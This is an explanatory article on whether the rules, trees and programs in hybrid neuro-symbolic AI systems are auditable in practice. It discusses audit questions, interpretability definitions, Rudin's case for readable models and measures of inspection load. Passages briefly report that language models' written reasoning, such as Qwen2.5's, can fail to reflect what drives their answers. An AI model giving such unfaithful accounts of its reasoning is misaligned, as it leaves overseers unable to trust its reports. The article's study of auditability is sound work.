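# Are the explicit parts of hybrid AI systems auditable in practice?

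## Hybrid systems and what an audit of one asks

A hybrid AI system combines a learned neural network with at least one explicit part, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or a short program. Researchers usually call the field neuro-symbolic AI. The network, or neural component, turns raw input such as camera pixels or recorded speech into a more compact form, using numerical weights, often many millions of them, that are learned in training and that people haven't named. The explicit part, or structural component, consists of symbols in a notation with a defined meaning, so someone who knows the notation can read it without running the system.

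The explicit and neural parts of a hybrid system each make up for a weakness in the other. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s consisted almost entirely of explicit structure. MYCIN, a medical program of that era, could display the rules behind a diagnosis. But such systems were brittle in noisy settings and could not learn from images or sound, according to *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review of symbolic explanation in deep learning by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano. Neural networks learn very well from that kind of data, but nobody can read the reasons for an answer from the weights.

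Stan and colleagues classed 123 of 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025, about 45 per cent, as hybrids in a strict sense, meaning that symbolic computation is part of how the system produces its output. Another 79 extract a readable description from a trained network, but the network still makes the decisions by itself. The remaining 71 use rules to shape training, and the deployed system may contain no readable part.

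### Kinds of structure

Seven kinds of structural component come up repeatedly. The medical examples below are toy cases from Stan and colleagues.

- A rule set is a list of if–then statements. One of them might be: if the patient is over 60 and smokes, the risk is high.
- A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Is cholesterol above 240? If so, is blood pressure above 140? If so, the risk is high. Each route from the top of the tree to an end point amounts to one rule.
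- A causal graph consists of named quantities joined by arrows, where an arrow means that changing the first quantity changes the second: rain → wet road → longer braking distance.
- A concept layer is a row of named outputs partway through a network. A bird classifier of this type first predicts wing colour and beak shape, and a weighted sum of those predictions then picks the species.
- A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a Pacman puzzle in which a network labels each square of a five-by-five grid as empty, ghost, player or flag. A symbolic program then computes the shortest route from player to flag that avoids the ghosts.
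- A program is an executable list of steps: start at zero, add 2 for a fever, add 1 for a cough, flag the patient if the total is at least 2. (A fever is enough, a cough alone is not.)
- A specification is a statement in formal logic of what a system must or must not do, for instance that the car stops whenever a pedestrian is on the road. It produces no answers of its own. Engineers check the system against it, either in advance or while the system runs, by means of a filter that blocks any action in violation.

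Hybrid systems also differ in how the network connects to the explicit part. In a pipeline, the network passes symbols to the explicit part. Other designs compile the rules into the network's layers, so a trace lists which rules were active and how strongly. In others, one part calls the other when needed; for example, a game-playing search calls a network to evaluate a position.

### One image through a driving system

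Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a driving system that is about as small as a hybrid can get. It is a pipeline. A network takes an image from a dashboard camera and outputs a value for each of two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light". Then comes one written rule:

pedestrian ∨ red_light ⇒ stop

The symbol ∨ means "or", with "both" included. If neither concept is present, the car may proceed.

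Suppose the camera captures a crossing where the light is green and a woman is pushing a pram across the road. The network outputs 0.97 for "pedestrian" and 0.04 for "red light". In the simplest arrangement, any value above 0.5 counts as true, so "pedestrian" is true and "red light" is false. The condition needs only one true concept, so the car stops.

Some hybrid systems keep the numbers and reason with probabilities instead. If the designers treat the two concepts as independent, the probability that at least one is present is 1 − (1 − 0.97) × (1 − 0.04), or about 0.97, so the car stops again. Both versions can log the decision as "pedestrian yes, red light no, stop rule applied". Anyone can read that in a few seconds, which is much of the appeal of hybrid systems.

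The log entry doesn't show how the network got from pixels to 0.97. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that an explanation of this sort describes the symbolic steps accurately but doesn't explain why the network produced those symbols. The two concepts may also be wrong, because designers often train such a network only on whether the car should have stopped, without labelling the pedestrians or the lights. A network trained this way can get every stop right while using the wrong concepts.

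The example simplifies a research task called BDD-OIA. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes the data as frames from driving videos, about 16,000 of them for training. Each frame is labeled for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and 21 yes-or-no concepts. The rules are longer than those in the example but of the same type. In the version in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle each requires a stop, and another rule forbids stopping and moving forward at once.

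### The questions, and who asks them

Someone auditing the driving system might want to know any of five things.

1. What will it do on a given input? With the rule and the two concept values in hand, a reviewer can work out "stop" on paper. With only the photograph, the reviewer must also guess what the network will output.
2. Why did it do what it did? Paul and colleagues work backwards. They first look for a minimal set of symbols that forces the decision. For the crossing, "pedestrian" is enough, because the car would have stopped whatever the colour of the light. Then they look for the parts of the image that led the network to output that symbol.
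3. Does it ever break a stated rule? This concerns every possible input. Marconato and colleagues give the example of asking whether the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The written rule guarantees a stop whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is true. Whether the symbol is true whenever a pedestrian is there depends on the network.
4. Where is it wrong? The fault may lie in the rule, which omits stop signs, or in the network, which may miss people at night.
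5. What would a change do? Marconato and colleagues consider an exception under which the car may proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. An engineer can write that in one line. The auditor wants to know which decisions it alters, including any that nobody meant to alter.

An auditor can get only part of the answer to nearly every one of these questions from the explicit structure. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026), which deals with language models that carry out steps in business processes, divides an auditor's questions in much the same way. The explicit process model shows why the agent ran a step at that point. For what evidence the agent considered, the auditor has to turn to the language model, whose stated rationale is reconstructed after the fact and may not match the internal computation. The validation record kept between the two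 shows whether the step satisfied the formal constraints. According to the paper, no single explanation technique covers all three questions.

Paul and colleagues are more pessimistic about human understanding, because they think the interactions between the two components make a system's operation harder for people to follow. They also think the division of labour helps an automated explainer, since well-understood logical tools can analyse the symbolic part and the network has smaller jobs to do. These two views are compatible, but the second is about software that computes explanations, and a person still has to use those explanations.

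Reviewers differ in what they know and how much time they have. A developer wants to find a bug and can read the notation. A domain expert, such as a doctor or a traffic engineer, knows whether a rule is sensible but may never have seen a logical formula. A regulator wants evidence that a duty has been met. Stan and colleagues list several such duties, including the European Union AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems log events automatically and the requirement that American lenders give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Any of these reviewers may also use another AI model for part of the reading.

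The affected person usually has one decision to deal with and no access to the system. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, draw on interviews with 14 experts in AI regulation to argue that citizens may need to contest an algorithm's decision about them more than to verify the algorithm. Few tools exist for this purpose. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) sets out to check whether public agencies' explanations to individuals are legally adequate, and reports that no earlier neuro-symbolic system had been designed to do so.

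### The claim of inherent auditability

Guo and colleagues' main claim is much broader. They present neuro-symbolic AI as "an enabling approach for inherently auditable systems". They object that existing standards mostly check whether an organisation has procedures for managing risk, and never examine individual decisions. So they define auditing as a property of the technology: "the architectural capacity to inspect, verify, and correct a system's internal reasoning". In their cover letter to the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, they promise "tangible, architectural guarantees of safety".

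They divide this capacity under three headings. Verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for all possible inputs. Traceability means being able to reconstruct the exact chain of steps behind a decision. Correction means changing the system's behaviour reliably without retraining the whole of it. They then rate five families of architecture:

| Family | Example | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
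|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network feeds symbols to a reasoner | Concept bottleneck models | Low | High | High |
| Logic built into the training objective or the network | Logic Tensor Networks | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Networks inside a logic program | DeepProbLog, Scallop | Medium | High | Medium |
| Symbolic solver guided by a network | AlphaGeometry | High | High | Low |
| Language model with a knowledge graph | GreaseLM | Low | High | High |

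No family rates high in every column. The driving system belongs in the top row, and it rates low for verification because nobody can prove that the network will recognise a pedestrian in all lighting. Its rating for correction is high because a person can overwrite a wrong concept and run the rule again.

The headings cover three of the five audit questions fairly directly: whether the system breaks a rule, why it acted, and what a change would do. Traceability partly covers finding where the system is wrong, because a trace can show whether the error is in a concept or a rule. No heading covers predicting what the system will do, the question that most obviously calls for tests with people.

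Guo and colleagues base their ratings on how the architectures work, not on how well auditors performed. They included a study in the survey only if it proposed or evaluated an architecture for one of the three purposes, so the survey is good evidence of what designers intend but weaker evidence of how often they achieve it. They also acknowledge that an auditor cannot trust a log if the real computation departs from it. Their most striking evidence about people is that clinicians' trust rose from roughly 67 to 94 per cent when neuro-symbolic explanations replaced purely neural ones. They describe the result as replicated across several healthcare studies but cite only one, and greater trust does not show that clinicians catch more errors.

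Others hold similar views. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) calls for a shift from explaining trained models to building auditable ones, with checkpoints where a person can read and alter what passes through. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025), Richards, Yaros and colleagues tested the robustness and calibration of hybrids experimentally, but ranked their interpretability by definition. They counted a system as more interpretable if it has an intermediate representation and a trace of how it reached the answer, so a hybrid ranks higher even if no one has tried to read it.

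There is little evidence from actual readers. In their review of 273 studies, Stan and colleagues call human-subject studies "scarce" and ask for user studies or protocols designed around auditors wherever the stakes are high. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), an earlier survey of 191 studies, urged caution about the explainability of these systems even where the logic is readable.

Studies with people are also scarce across explainable AI as a whole. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which 128, or 0.7 per cent, included a study with people. A keyword search will miss some, but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the figure at 7 per cent. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, puts the share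 at 11 per cent in a different sample of machine-learning papers.

Suh and colleagues recorded that some authors ran no human study because they held that their method was explainable by design and so didn't need one. This reason bears directly on hybrids. Many of the studies that did involve people asked them little more than whether they found the explanation explainable, which is not one of the five questions above.

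Marra and colleagues call a system "interpretable by design" only if its symbolic reasoning has bounded complexity and its symbols mean the same thing in the network as in the rules. A structural component is auditable if it helps a particular reviewer answer a particular question, which requires four conditions. The reviewer must have a manageable amount to read and questions that someone can answer from it. The symbols must mean what their names suggest, and the readable part must actually determine the decision.

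## What it means for a component to be inherently auditable

Anyone who knows that ∨ means "or" can print out the driving rule and read it. We would have to test the printout on traffic engineers to find out whether they would notice that it omits stop signs. People use "inherently auditable" to mean both that a component can be read and that a reader would notice its errors, so it is easy to offer evidence for the first and claim the second. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) makes a similar complaint about machine learning in general, that many authors declare their models interpretable without argument and that it isn't clear what these models have in common.

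### Five properties behind one word

Someone who calls a component auditable may mean any of these:

- Access: the reviewer can get hold of the full contents.
- A defined notation: the symbols have fixed rules, so two competent readers who work through the same contents on the same input reach the same output.
- Readable parts: each piece means something to the reviewer by itself, like a test for blood pressure above 150.
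- A whole that a person can simulate: the reviewer can take an input and work out the output by hand in reasonable time.
- Success at a review task: in a test, the reviewer really does predict outputs, find faults or correct them.

A component with the first two properties is formally inspectable, which a designer can achieve by publishing a file and a manual. The last property, practical understanding, is the only one that requires measuring how well people do.

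Most of Lipton's own terms fall in between. Simulatability concerns the whole model and requires that a person be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. For a decision tree, this can mean going through the entire tree or only the path from the top to the end point that gives a single prediction. The tree may have thousands of nodes even when that path is short, so a person may be able to work out any one answer without understanding the tree as a whole.

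A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Even a part that looks intuitive can mislead. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it can be proved to converge on a unique solution. That is little help to someone auditing a finished rule set. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), however, uses the same term to mean that a model produces its outputs by a clear procedure.

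"Reasonable time" is vague, but people can work through so little of a very large model that the vagueness hardly matters. A deep enough decision tree or a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable.

Researchers still tend to label models by type. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods, classing decision trees as simulatable, linear models as decomposable and nearest-neighbour methods as algorithmically transparent. These labels apply to the whole method, so a decision tree counts as simulatable however large it grows. They acknowledge that interpretability can't be compared objectively across such different models, so they use structural proxies such as tree size and compare the methods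 mainly on predictive performance.

Simulatability can be tested with written questions. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey about mathematical formulas. The survey measured simulatability by the share of correct multiple-choice answers about a formula's output, and decomposability by questions about how the formula behaves as one variable varies over an interval. The researchers found no standard protocol for measuring either property.

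Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, go further and treat interpretability as a latent property, one that nobody can set or observe directly. A designer can set the number of inputs or choose whether to display the model's workings. A researcher can observe whether people predict the model's output, follow its advice when they should, or catch its mistakes. They argue that users' behaviour, not the modeller's intuition, should define what counts as interpretable. Improving one of these outcomes may not improve the others, and in their experiments displaying the model's workings made people worse at catching large mistakes.

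### Auditable for whom, for what and in how long

Because outcomes can diverge like this, auditability depends on the question as well as the reviewer. It also depends on the time available. Within that time, a component is auditable if it gives the reviewer a positive gain:

gain = P(correct answer with the component) − P(correct answer without it)

Everything else the reviewer may use stays the same in both cases.

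Suppose 100 traffic engineers have ten minutes each to decide whether the driving system's design guarantees a stop at a stop sign. Fifty can only feed photographs to the system and watch what it does. The other fifty can also read the rule. If 45 engineers with the rule and 30 without it answer correctly, the gain from reading the rule is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

The gain may be zero, because the question was easy without the component or because nobody can read the component in the time available. It can also be negative. If the network has learned to output "red light" for something else, an engineer who trusts the name may do worse than one who has only the photographs.

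Users' preference for a component doesn't show that it helps them. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* reports that clinical users consistently preferred decision trees to two other explanation formats, but it leaves open whether the trees improve understanding or clinical performance. Users' confidence is no better as a measure, since Suh and colleagues note that domain experts can be vastly overconfident about explanation methods they helped create.

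A weakness of this definition is that testers can score only questions whose answers they already know. A good result on planted faults is therefore indirect evidence about faults nobody has thought of.

How auditable a component is depends on who examines it and in what domain, although "inherently" suggests a property the component has by itself. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that calling a model inherently transparent assumes observers who judge it so, and that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension. Even Rudin (2018), whose *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is a leading argument for inherently interpretable models, holds that interpretability depends on the domain and has no all-purpose definition.

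A component can still be called inherently auditable if it has a positive gain for a wide range of reviewers and questions, in the time those reviewers would really have. In the same way, a generator is portable if most adults can carry it a useful distance. Whoever makes the claim should say how wide the range is. "Any ward nurse can work out this score for any patient within a minute" is a strong claim that a hospital could refute in an afternoon. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

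*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) also defines interpretability relative to a reviewer, a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. A model is interpretable for that user if it uses the vocabulary as the user does, if the named concepts determine its output, and if it combines concepts only in ways the user can handle. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement even if every condition is clear. Engineers can measure these properties or build them in without recruiting anyone, which is an advantage over the gain. But the user is idealised, and finding out whether nurses or regulators resemble this user requires a test.

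### Four hard cases

The properties come apart most clearly in components that have some of them and lack others.

| Component | Access | Defined notation | Readable parts | Whole that a person can simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with a million correct rows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any one row, but not the whole |
| Short program with meaningless variable names | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
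| Ten-line rule list | Yes | Yes | Each condition, but not each rule alone | Yes, with care |
| Simple model that its owner keeps secret | Owner only | Yes | For the owner | For the owner |

Each of the lookup table's million rows states an input and its output. A reviewer who wants one output can find its row and read it, but checking whether any row breaks a stated rule would take about 35 eight-hour days at one row per second. The reviewer could instead check a random sample. A thousand rows without an error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of rows are wrong, which still allows for 3,000 bad ones. Running an opaque model on a thousand random inputs would give the same assurance, so the printed table adds nothing for this purpose. A reviewer with a database tool needs only seconds to list every row that has a pedestrian and the action "proceed".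 The table is therefore auditable on that question only for the reviewer with the tool, although all million rows are correct and both reviewers have all of them.

With the names stripped out, the earlier program that scores fever and cough starts x at 0, adds 2 if a, adds 1 if b, and returns whether x is at least 2. Anyone can work out its output, and a careful reader will see that b never makes a difference, because a is enough alone and b is not. But the reader can't tell whether that is a fault. Ignoring a cough may be sensible, but if b stands for chest pain, the program is dangerous. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) makes the point that evidence from a model's workings has no meaning until someone interprets it. The stripped program is also a counterexample to a widely used scheme in *Explainable Artificial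 Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), which treats every simulatable model as decomposable.

The rule list is short and has sensible names, but its lines depend on each other. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives a medical list whose third line appears to predict diabetes for anyone aged 60 or over with a body mass index above a threshold. That line applies only if the first two do not, so the patient must also not be a smoker aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and must not be at risk of depression. By the tenth line, a reader has to keep in mind nine earlier rules that did not apply.

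Lakkaraju and colleagues tested people on such lists and on sets of rules that each apply independently. With the independent rules, people were 17 per cent more accurate on multiple-choice questions about the boundaries between classes and 22 per cent faster. They were three times as accurate when describing a whole class in writing. Most people described both formats as a set of separate conditions, which is wrong for a list. The study compared two readable formats, so it doesn't measure the gain over having no rules. Independent rules also have a drawback, because two may apply to the same case, or none may. In these experiments the model fell back on a tie-breaker or a default answer in 14 to 22 per cent of cases.

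A model that is simple enough to understand still can't be audited if it is secret. Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated to understand from those that are merely proprietary, and thinks COMPAS is merely proprietary. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors, but its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company published it. Rudin compares it with a three-rule model that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates on those data are similar to those of COMPAS. A defence lawyer can check the three rules but can't check COMPAS, because it is unpublished.

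A model's owner can explain its decisions while keeping part of the model secret. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, consider a lender who must give reasons for refusing credit but doesn't want competitors to use them to reconstruct the model. Their method adds true but unnecessary conditions to the rule that applied. If the rule refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, a 19-year-old applicant might be told that the lender refuses people with an income below $5,000 who are 20 or younger. Zhong and colleagues count this explanation as faithful because everyone who fits the description is refused.

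The applicant now has a sufficient reason for the decision, meaning a set of facts that guarantees it, but may well wrongly conclude that turning 21 would help. The lender's own staff can still audit everything, as can a regulator with a right to see the model. An outside auditor who can only submit test applications is in the same position as the competitor, and the method is designed to reveal as little as possible to the competitor.

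### The argument for building readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop attaching explanations to opaque models and use readable models from the start. Her premises are that an after-the-fact explanation can differ from what the model does, that a readable model is its own explanation, and that a readable model need not be less accurate.

#### An after-the-fact explanation can differ from the model

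Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about it in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

An imitation can match a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model works. Age and criminal record correlate with race in American data, so an imitation that uses race could closely match a model that uses only age and record. Defendants who relied on the imitation would then get a false account of their scores. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

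Language models that write out their reasoning are a newer example. Barbiero and colleagues had Qwen2.5 give answers with written reasoning, and measured how far the two depended on the same information. The scores were above 0.8 on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (no dependence).

The best objection is that an explanation can be exact without being a copy of the model. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) use logic-based software to compute a minimal sufficient reason for a prediction, much as Paul and colleagues do with the symbols in a hybrid. This reason is provably correct, and it can be far smaller than the model because it covers only one prediction. Lipton also argues that a looser explanation may still be useful, as when a diagnostic model points a doctor to similar past cases.

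So Rudin goes too far in saying that explanations must be wrong. But exact explanations require a model that the software can analyse, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev demonstrate theirs on decision trees and rule lists. They regard this as a good reason to use such models, so they come close to Rudin's conclusion, though by a different argument.

#### A readable model is its own explanation

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object to this premise too. They call a model comprehensible only if a person can find, by reading it, a sufficient reason that contains nothing superfluous. Then they show how hard this is with a list of seven lines and six yes-or-no inputs:

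1. If x1 and x3, answer 1.
2. Otherwise, if x2, x4 and x6, answer 0.
3. Otherwise, if x3 but not x1, answer 1.
4. Otherwise, if x4 and x6, answer 0.
5. Otherwise, if neither x1 nor x3, answer 1.
6. Otherwise, if x6, answer 0.
7. Otherwise, answer 1.

Suppose x2, x4 and x6 are true and the rest are false. Line 2 applies, and the answer is 0. The exact reason is that x4 and x6 are true and x3 is false. The obvious explanation, that x2, x4 and x6 are true, matches the conditions in line 2 but is wrong. It omits the necessary condition that x3 is false. If x1 and x3 became true as well, line 1 would apply and the answer would be 1. It also includes x2, which is irrelevant because line 4 would give 0 without it as long as x3 stays false.

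A defender of the premise can reply that this standard is too strict. Someone who reports the full trace (line 1 failed because x3 was false, then line 2 applied) has given a correct explanation with one surplus condition. Some formats also avoid the problem. Rudin describes a credit model that refuses a loan if any one of several combinations of conditions is present, such as a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent trades. Even if the model has hundreds of combinations, the lender can show a refused applicant one that applies, which is a sufficient reason for the refusal.

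The reply is fair, but it implies that although a readable model contains everything an explanation needs, the reader still has to extract it. For some questions about rule lists, that is hard even for a computer. The people in Lakkaraju and colleagues' study who ignored the order of the rules had the complete model in front of them. A model can therefore be formally inspectable without being understood in practice, even if it has only seven lines.

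#### Accuracy need not suffer

Rudin restricts this premise mainly to structured data, such as tables whose columns are already meaningful, like age or number of late payments. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results and fix the data made a much bigger difference.

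There is also a theoretical argument. Finite data often allow many different models to come close to the best accuracy, and Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. "Probably" matters here, because the argument gives a reason to look for such a model and no guarantee of finding one. The search itself amounts to minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

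where λ is the price of each additional rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule must remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. The problem is computationally hard in general, and Billa and colleagues found in 2026 that methods which enforce this kind of sparsity took significantly longer to train.

Several recent papers treat the question of whether interpretable models are less accurate as nearly settled. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes interpretable models as comparable in performance to powerful opaque ones, and the literature review in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) says the expected loss of accuracy is seldom observed in practice.

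*XNNTab* (2025) reports more mixed results on seven tabular datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. On three of them, the better of a decision tree and a logistic regression came within 0.03 of the best opaque model. On the dataset with the largest gap, the tree scored 0.448 and the best opaque model 0.638. The paper's own network, which it classes as fully interpretable, beat the best opaque model or came within 0.02 of it on six of the seven datasets. These scores don't measure how easily a person can simulate a network of that kind.

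*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last step of a large pretrained model for tables with a weighted average of training examples, so that a reader can see how much each example counted. The modified model's accuracy over 55 datasets was 82.88 per cent, within 0.2 per cent of the original. However, only the last step became readable, and a network still determines which examples resemble each other.

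The strongest objection concerns data without meaningful columns. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to keep up with deep networks, so they gain accuracy by giving up decomposability. The problem is worse for language. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories and made one predict each next word from 623 named concepts alone. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a channel that bypasses the concepts closed most of the gap, but when they switched that channel off in their best design, perplexity went back to roughly the level of concepts alone. They claim in the abstract that the interpretable models match opaque ones, which is stronger than their results support. Hybrid systems exist largely to deal with images, sound and text,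 so this experiment is more relevant to them than the tables are.

Rudin gives an example from images, a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training pictures and is about as accurate as the network it came from. The policy proposal also doesn't require interpretable models to match opaque ones on every task. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would prohibit deploying an opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Anyone with the test data can check the reported accuracy, but somebody also has to decide which models count as interpretable. If a model can qualify by the name of its method alone, a vendor could comply with a decision tree that no reviewer can use.

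## How much there is to read

A reviewer can check a decision tree with four end points in a minute. But many of the most accurate methods for tables of data add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Each condition is as plain as "is cholesterol above 240?", but there are too many for a reviewer to check.

### Counting the conditions

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, defines three measures of audit load that apply to trees, rules and sums of terms alike:

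- Model units are the non-zero coefficients in the finished model, which means the separate pieces that can raise or lower a score.
- Model inspection units are the conditions someone must read to go through the whole model. For a tree, they include every condition on every route from the top to an end point with a non-zero coefficient. Each term outside the trees adds one.
- Instance inspection units are the conditions consulted for one prediction, averaged over test cases.

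The driving rule has two conditions, "pedestrian" and "red light", so it has two model inspection units. The count excludes the network that supplies those concepts.

XGBoost, a popular program for tabular data, builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Suppose a model has 200 full trees of depth 4. Each tree has 2⁴ = 16 end points, and the route to each end point passes 4 conditions.

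one prediction: 200 × 4 = 800 conditions

whole model: 200 × 16 × 4 = 12,800 conditions

At five seconds per condition, a reviewer would need over an hour to read the conditions for one prediction and almost 18 hours for the whole model. The larger figure counts many tests more than once, because the test at the top of a tree lies on all 16 routes. A diagram of each tree would show only 15 tests, so the reviewer would have 3,000 to read in total, less than a quarter as many as when the routes are listed separately.

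Someone who read every condition would still have to combine the ones that involve the same feature. Krishnamoorthy imagines a cardiac model in which "oldpeak", a measurement from an exercise electrocardiogram, appears in 30 trees at 15 different thresholds. A cardiologist who wants to know how the model uses oldpeak has to find all 30 trees and work out their combined effect.

### From readable rules to an unreadable model

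Some methods try to avoid this by keeping only a few rules or trees. Krishnamoorthy fitted three of them (RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS) to five datasets and found three patterns that make a prediction hard to trace even when every rule is clear. In all three methods, several rules can contribute to the same score.

The clearest cases come from a RuleFit model that classifies crabs, using columns named index, FL and BD. One rule subtracts 1.23 from the score if index is at most 23.5, FL at most 17.3 and BD at most 11.45. A second rule adds 0.17 if index is at most 26, FL at most 17.75 and BD at most 11.3. Each rule matches 38 crabs in the training data, and 36 crabs match both. Anyone who reads only the second rule will think the crabs it matches get a higher score, but for nearly all of them the two rules together lower the score by 1.06.

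The same model has nested thresholds. It subtracts 0.87 if index is at most 23.5 and FL is at most 17.1, and 0.11 if index is at most 24.5 and FL is at most 18.05. Every crab that meets the narrower rule also meets the wider one, so the model subtracts 0.98 in total. Seven rules on these two columns form ten nested pairs, so the model has no single FL cut-off for a biologist to check.

An average of 6.7 to 19.2 RuleFit rules applied to each new case, depending on the dataset, and one case triggered 35. The reader also has to check that the other rules don't apply, which is presumably why RuleFit's load for one prediction is about the same as its load for the whole model.

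Rule lists avoid all this because only the first matching rule applies. But that also means no rule can be read by itself, as the diabetes list and the seven-line list in the previous section showed. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) gives this as a reason to prefer unordered rules.

A count of conditions does not capture how each rule in an ordered list depends on the rules before it. A list of ten rules with two conditions each has 20 conditions. The tenth rule applies only if the other nine have failed, and a rule of the form "a and b" can fail in two ways: a is false, or a is true and b is false. Rewriting the tenth rule so that it stands alone could therefore produce as many as 2⁹ = 512 separate rules.

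Unordered rules can conflict, as they did in Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiments, so *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) treats rules that never overlap as the ideal. Most methods allow overlap and, according to *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024), typically settle conflicts with an ad hoc ranking, which reintroduces an order. If the more accurate rule wins, for example, a reader needs to know every rule's accuracy as well as its conditions. The 2024 paper instead drops the ranking and uses a score that penalises overlap unless the overlapping rules predict similar probabilities, so it matters less which matching rule the reader looks at.

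### A method that limits the load

Each case follows exactly one route through a single decision tree, so the routes never overlap. Krishnamoorthy's three-stage method extends this property to a source-disjoint ensemble, a small group of trees that share no variables.

1. Set a feature budget. The program starts with the original columns of the table. It adds up to K yes-or-no patterns, each built from at most two columns, and up to K arithmetic combinations such as the product of two columns. For each addition it records which original variables went into it.
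2. Grow the trees. As in XGBoost, each tree is fitted to the errors that remain. Once the program accepts a tree, it withdraws every variable in that tree from later trees. Oldpeak can then appear in one tree at most. The program keeps the tree's branches but throws away the scores at its end points.
3. Fit all the coefficients together. A single logistic regression assigns a score to every end point of every tree, and to leftover columns that no tree used, which are called direct terms. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets many of them to exactly zero.

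The score for a patient is then

constant + one end-point score from each tree + direct terms

Before training, the designer can calculate the maximum amount there will be to read. With the default limits of 10 trees, 12 end points per tree and a depth of 8, the trees can hold at most 10 × 12 × 8 = 960 conditions, and each direct term adds one more.

Krishnamoorthy compared the method with five others on twelve datasets, most of them medical. Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model that sums one curve per variable and, optionally, terms for some pairs of variables.

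| Method | Mean AUC | Inspection units, whole model: mean (median) | Inspection units, one prediction: mean | Whole model, breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-disjoint ensemble | 0.830 | 72 (37) | 30 | 46 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 (68) | 78 | 63 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 (1,034) | 279 | 1,478 |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 (4,844) | 342 | 5,101 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.853 | 13,597 (514) | 29 | 12,593 |

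The new method's whole-model load is 9 to 87 times smaller than XGBoost's. The factor of 87 comes from a six-variable problem so easy that nearly every method solved it perfectly. A more typical result is the 17-fold reduction on a heart disease dataset, from 1,247 units to 75. Krishnamoorthy considers 75 few enough to read in full and thinks 1,247 would require automated tools.

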